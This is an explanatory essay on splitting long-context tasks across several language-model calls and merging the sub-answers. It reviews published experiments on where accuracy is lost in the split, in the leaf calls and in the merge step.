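A merge step can fail even when every sub-answer is true. The model may combine them badly, or they may lack information needed to combine them correctly. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate these two causes from mistakes in the sub-answers.

### Three places to lose the answer

Their method is to compare four scores on the same task. Here is an example with invented numbers:

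| Case | Score | Share of the score above | Loss (−ln of the share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answer | 1.00 | – | – |
| Ideal sub-answers, best possible merge | 0.80 | *D* = 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Ideal sub-answers, actual merge | 0.60 | *M* = 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Actual sub-answers, actual merge | 0.45 | *A* = 0.75 | 0.29 |

Ideal sub-answers are the best that leaf calls could return in the format they have to use, such as a limited number of words. *D* is the share of the score that survives the division of the task, *M* the share that survives the merging model's own failings, and *A* the share that survives faults in the sub-answers. The final score, relative to a perfect one, is their product:

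*D* × *M* × *A* = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45.

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, 0.22 + 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.80, so the three losses can be compared directly. In this example, better models could not raise the score above 0.80 unless the split or the format of the sub-answers changed.

*A* depends on the merging model as well as the leaf calls. If a merge step corrects a false sub-answer, *A* stays close to 1. A low *A* can therefore mean that the leaf calls produce bad sub-answers, or that the merge step doesn't correct false ones.

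Measuring the three shares requires ideal sub-answers, which nobody has for most tasks. Xu and colleagues didn't have them either, so they varied the chunk size and prompts and inferred from the final scores which loss was largest.

### Six tasks, whole and split

They used six kinds of task with inputs of 128,000 tokens. A single call merged all the sub-answers, so the trees had two levels. The tasks were to look up the value stored under a key, find a number by its rank in a long list (such as the second smallest), answer open or multiple-choice questions, summarize a text, and work out which character's name is missing from a script. The ranges below cover chunk sizes from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

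| Task | GPT-4o mini, single pass | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, single pass | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Number by rank | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Multiple choice | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summary | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
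| Missing name | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

The scores are accuracies, except for open questions and summaries, where they measure overlap with a reference text. Splitting clearly helped with lookup and finding numbers at every chunk size. Its effect is less clear in the middle rows. Llama's multiple-choice score varies between 0.15 and 0.46 with no steady trend, and guessing among four options would give 0.25.

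The number task also shows that some leaf errors matter little. With 1,000-token chunks, the list needs about 128 leaf calls. On a separate 1,000-token list, GPT-4o mini found the right number 71% of the time and Llama 63%. At those rates, the final answer would almost never be right if every leaf had to be right. Yet the split versions were right 49% and 47% of the time, presumably because most of the mistakes were in chunks without the numbers that matter.

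Both weaker models also beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 on this task in a single pass. Xu and colleagues argue that splitting must eventually do better because a single model's loss grows faster than the length of its input. GPT-4o's results don't clearly show that growth. Its logarithmic loss on the number task rose by only 80% when the length doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, and it made no errors on lookup at any length.

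Splitting never beat the single pass at finding the missing name. Llama's score fell from 0.17 with the largest chunks to 0.04 with the smallest. Xu and colleagues blame the splitting, because the clues to who is speaking lie in exchanges throughout the script. This is plausible, but a merge step that handled good clues badly could produce the same scores, and the single pass also did poorly.

### A right answer to the wrong question

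Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and a program cuts the list into two chunks, "3, 12, 30" and "7, 9, 25". If each leaf call gets the original question, the correct sub-answers are 12 and 9, but the answer for the whole list is 7. Each leaf call has to return its two smallest numbers instead. The merge step then receives 3, 12, 7 and 9, and can pick out 7.

If a deeper tree is used to find the second-smallest number, the merges below the root must also return two numbers each, and only the root should answer the original question. For the tenth-smallest number, each call below the root must return ten. For the median of a long list, every chunk would have to return all its numbers, so splitting would save nothing.

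Xu and colleagues used a separate model call, the planner, to rewrite the prompts for the leaves and the merge, and let it revise them once after seeing mistakes on practice examples. For this question, the planner correctly asked each leaf for its two smallest numbers. Its prompts scored higher on the number task and on multiple choice than simple prompts that passed the task on unchanged. The team counts the difference as a loss in merging, but by their own definitions much of it must belong elsewhere, because no merging model could recover the 7 from 12 and 9.

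### True facts, wrong conclusion

A different failure occurs when a model has the facts it needs and still draws the wrong conclusion. For example, it might correctly give two singers' birth dates and still name the wrong one as older. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer all the sub-questions. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) gives the figure as around 40%.

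The model had to recall both facts and combine them in a single pass, whereas a merge step has the facts in its input. The gap narrowed when the model wrote out its reasoning, and narrowed further when it asked and answered follow-up questions. Some of the 40% must therefore come from not having the facts written out, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often merging fails.

*When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (Wei, Lawrie and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing a merge. People had written the sub-questions, so bad splits were unlikely to be the problem. The team sorted 50 wrong answers from a model with no training on split questions. In 21 cases the dataset was at fault, for example because its answer key left out a valid form of a name. In 20 of the other 29, an earlier sub-answer was already wrong, and in the remaining nine the model went wrong only at the last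 step.

One of those nine asked who was born first, Kwok Kin Pong or Edison Chen. The model correctly found their birth dates, 30 March 1987 and 7 October 1980. The program then inserted the dates into the last question, which asked for the lower of the two, and the model wrongly answered "Kwok". The answer had to be a name, but the last question contained no names and didn't show which date belonged to which person.

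*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests a newer model on merging eight attempts at the same task, and examines cases where at least one attempt was right but the merged answer was wrong. A set of very hard exam questions produced 19 such cases. In 13 of them, the model had retrieved the decisive evidence and then misread or ignored it. Plausible wrong attempts misled it in only two. All eight attempts answered the same question, so the proportions may well differ when the inputs are answers to different parts of a question.

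*Silo-Bench* (2026) also places the bottleneck in combining information. Up to 100 agents each hold part of the data and exchange messages, and some still answer wrongly after receiving everything. But the most common failure, at 37.2%, was answering too early. One agent submitted its answer after contacting 28 of the 100. In a task tree, the program can deliver all the sub-answers before the merge begins, so the early answers are weak evidence about merge steps.

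### What separate contexts cost

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues measured what is lost when a model answers sub-questions in isolation. They gave an Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three methods. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in a single context. In the third, separate calls answered the sub-questions, and a final call received the original question with all the sub-answers. For instance, to decide whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model asked what kind of animal he is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is.

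| Measure | Step by step | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost after a wrong hint | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Both sub-question methods used the same format, so the drop from 85.6% to 81.8% is a fair estimate of how much separate calls reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell on all four sets of questions. Separate calls still did slightly better than direct answers with worked examples, which scored 79.7%.

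The other two measures concern faithfulness, or how well the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. If a planted mistake in the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the reasoning. The final answer depended on the sub-answers more often with separate contexts. This makes the model's work easier to check, but a merge step that relies on its sub-answers also inherits their mistakes.

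About two-thirds of the answers survived a planted mistake even with separate contexts. This doesn't measure the recovery rate, because some mistakes may not have mattered and some answers were wrong from the start.

The wrong hint was an added line in which the user suggests an incorrect option. The calls that answered the sub-questions didn't see it. Subtracting the losses leaves accuracies of about 65%, 57% and 73%, so separate contexts became the most accurate method.

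### Five kinds of difficult sub-answer

Apart from answers in an unusable format, which better software can often repair, the experiments point to five kinds of sub-answer that are hard to merge:

| Sub-answer | Invented example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "She turned it down." | Observed; remedies measured, with mixed results |
| "Nothing found" | "The excerpt does not mention this." | Counted in one system |
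| Contradiction | "Born in 1980" and "born in 1987" | Observed; remedies measured only on mixed sets of questions |
| Weak signal | "He seemed nervous." | Inferred from scores on one task |
| Prose where the merge needs numbers or candidates | "Most people dressed up." | Remedies measured on several tasks |

Nobody has compared all five on the same tasks, so the order isn't a ranking.

### Missing referents

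In a merge step, the model can't use "she turned it down" unless the context shows who she is and what she refused. Sub-questions can lack context in the same way. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, and sometimes repeat them after getting no answer, but they did not count these cases. Their method partly addressed the problem by letting the model fill in an earlier answer before asking the next question, so "How big is he?" could become "How big is an average Great Dane?"

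*PerspectiveGap* (2026) could help fill the gap. It is a benchmark for the prompts that a main agent writes for its sub-agents, and it checks directly whether each prompt gives its sub-agent the right information, instead of inferring this from the final result.

Reppert and colleagues at Ought, which developed the research assistant Elicit, tested a more thorough remedy. They inspected the record of every call to find where an answer had gone wrong. One of their tasks was to describe the arms of medical trials (the groups that receive different treatments). Some of the selected paragraphs named the arms without making clear which trial they belonged to, so the team had a model add the missing context to each paragraph in square brackets.

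| Task | Without added context | With added context |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the experiments | 55% | 65% |
| Describing the arms | 78% | 75% |
| Finding how well participants kept to the treatment | 61% | 54% |

Reppert and colleagues report a gain on the first two tasks, but they compare against an older system that was also worse at selecting paragraphs. With the same selection, only the first task improved. Paragraphs about how well people kept to a treatment were mostly clear already, and the team found the added text distracting there.

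Xu and colleagues tried overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens, which should restore a name that appears just before a cut. With Llama, this brought no consistent gain, and on open questions with chunks of 16,000 tokens the score fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Many missing referents may lie more than 1,000 tokens before the cut. A merge step with access to the source could look them up, and source passages helped Ou and Lapata's merges restore missing facts.

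### "Nothing found"

In Ought's original system, a small model picked one paragraph of a paper as the most relevant to a question, and a language model either answered from that paragraph or said that it did not mention the answer. When asked how well participants kept to the treatment, the system got 64 of 135 answers wrong. In 51 of those, it answered "not mentioned" although the paper contained the information. Each time, the language model's answer was correct for the paragraph it was given, but the information was elsewhere in the paper.

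This system had no tree, but the same ambiguity arises in a merge step. A sub-answer of "nothing found" may mean that the document doesn't contain the answer, that the answer is in another chunk, or that the leaf call missed it.

Ought's most useful change was to treat "not mentioned" as a matter of degree. For each paragraph, the team calculated the probability the model assigned to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt", and they kept every paragraph for which it was low enough. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on this task, from 55% to 78% on describing the arms, and from 38% to 55% on questions about language-processing papers. Part of the gain came from passing on several paragraphs instead of one. But accuracy fell from 71% to 65% on whether a trial had used a placebo.

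With worked examples in the prompt as well, false "not mentioned" answers fell from 51 to 18, but answers that reported something the paper did not contain rose from 6 to 12.

Other systems discard these answers. In *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), leaf calls return "NO INFORMATION" when a chunk is irrelevant, and the merge steps ignore it. The prompts in *ConvMem* (2026) use "None" for the same purpose. Discarding empty answers makes sense when a single chunk holds the answer, but a lack of information can also be evidence. If no paragraph of a trial report suggests a placebo, there probably wasn't one, and Ought's program returned that answer. Neither *LLM×MapReduce* nor *ConvMem* tests the effect of discarding empty answers on its own.

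Empty contributions are also common in discussions between agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists 456 records in which communication broke down. In 186 of them, an agent contributed little or nothing useful, for example by leaving its turn blank, writing "UNKNOWN" or repeating the others. The count doesn't separate these cases or show how often an empty answer caused the final mistake.

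### Contradictions and stated confidence

Zhou and colleagues designed their system for chunks that depend on or contradict each other. Each leaf call returns the relevant facts, the reasoning, an answer, and a confidence score out of 5. When the results are too long for one call, intermediate merges return the same four parts, so they pass the evidence up the tree with the answer.

A score of 4 is useful only if it means the same thing in every chunk. To calibrate the scores, the prompt includes graded examples based on a short text about Jerry, who can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points, "Jerry will become an athlete in the future" gets 3.5, and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0.

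The team removed the calibration, then the four-part structure as well, and measured the scores of Llama 3 70B:

| Version | Lookup | English texts | Finding code errors | Finding numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.6 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| No calibration | 96.0 | 39.2 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
| No calibration, no structure | 97.1 | 25.9 | 46.5 | 56.0 |

Without structured answers, scores fell by a further 12 to 34 points on every task except lookup, where the sub-answer is just a value to copy. Calibration accounted for 1 to 5 points. The team removed the whole structure at once, so the table can't show whether the facts, the reasoning or the handling of empty answers helped most.

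The test also covers all questions, not only those where chunks disagreed, so it doesn't show that the confidence scores resolved any contradictions. They may not have, because a leaf call bases its confidence score on its own chunk, and a misleading chunk can seem clear. For example, the call that mistook a request to dance for a marriage proposal might well have reported a confidence of 5 points.

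Reppert and colleagues resolved contradictions with a fixed rule. For the placebo question, a language model judged each paragraph separately, and the judgments sometimes conflicted. If any paragraph indicated there was no placebo, a program gave that as the answer. Otherwise, if any paragraph indicated there was one, the program answered that there was. With this system, accuracy rose from 71% to 98% on 48 trials, but a simple keyword search scored 94%, so the task was not hard. A rule like this also requires knowing in advance which kind of statement to trust.

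A more general approach is to have agents discuss their disagreements. In *Consilience* (2026), each agent holds some of the facts, and the agents share evidence in stages and deal with conflicts explicitly. With 11 of 12 models, the agents did at least as well as a model that had all the facts but no discussion, and accuracy was 13 points higher on average. These figures use the best discussion policy for each model, which favors the method, and a discussion takes more computation than a single answer. Some of the gain may also come from sharing evidence in stages rather than from handling conflicts.

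### Weak signals

Suppose ten chapters of a detective novel each contain one weak, independent clue that doubles the odds of the butler being guilty. Starting from even odds, one clue raises the probability of guilt to 67%, so a leaf call that sees only that clue might reasonably answer "unclear". All ten clues together would make the odds 1,024 to 1, but a merge step can't recover that result from ten answers of "unclear".

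It could do so if each leaf call returned the clue and how strongly it pointed to the butler. A confidence score like Zhou and colleagues' instead measures how well the chunk supports the answer given. A merge step that ignored low-confidence answers would lose all ten clues.

The missing-name task comes closest to measuring this problem. Llama's score fell with smaller chunks, as one would expect if the clues were scattered, but Xu and colleagues did not check how many names required clues from several chunks. Passing the question down to the leaves, as in OpenAI's small trial, should help them detect faint clues, but that won't help if they still return only a conclusion.

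### Prose where the merge needs numbers or candidates

Xu and colleagues print a set of prompts for a multiple-choice question about what users plan to wear to a master's graduation. To answer it, the merge step needs a count, from each chunk, of the users who prefer each option. The planner instead wrote a leaf prompt for summarizing the details relevant to "one specific option", without naming the option. Its merge prompt was for writing an overview and left out the instruction to choose an answer. The planner's prompts raised scores on this kind of question overall, so most were presumably better than these.

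Ought's traces contained similar losses. When asked how well participants had kept to a treatment, the model answered that both groups "had good compliance" but omitted the paper's figure of about 400 kcal a day. After the model was given worked examples showing how much detail to include, accuracy rose from 61% to 70%, and from 55% to 69% on the questions about language-processing papers. These were final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how a merge step would have handled them.

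For questions about totals, the best remedy may be to avoid prose. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Google's Gemma model on 174 questions about long lists of records. The model received either all the records or a compact aggregate of them. It answered 99.4% of the questions correctly with the aggregate and at most 43.1% with the full records.

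Much of that gap comes from length, since 80 of the tasks exceeded the 150,000-token limit and counted as wrong for the model that read everything. All 75 of its right answers must have come from the 94 tasks that fit, so its accuracy on those was 80%. With the aggregate, Gemma missed at most one of the 94.
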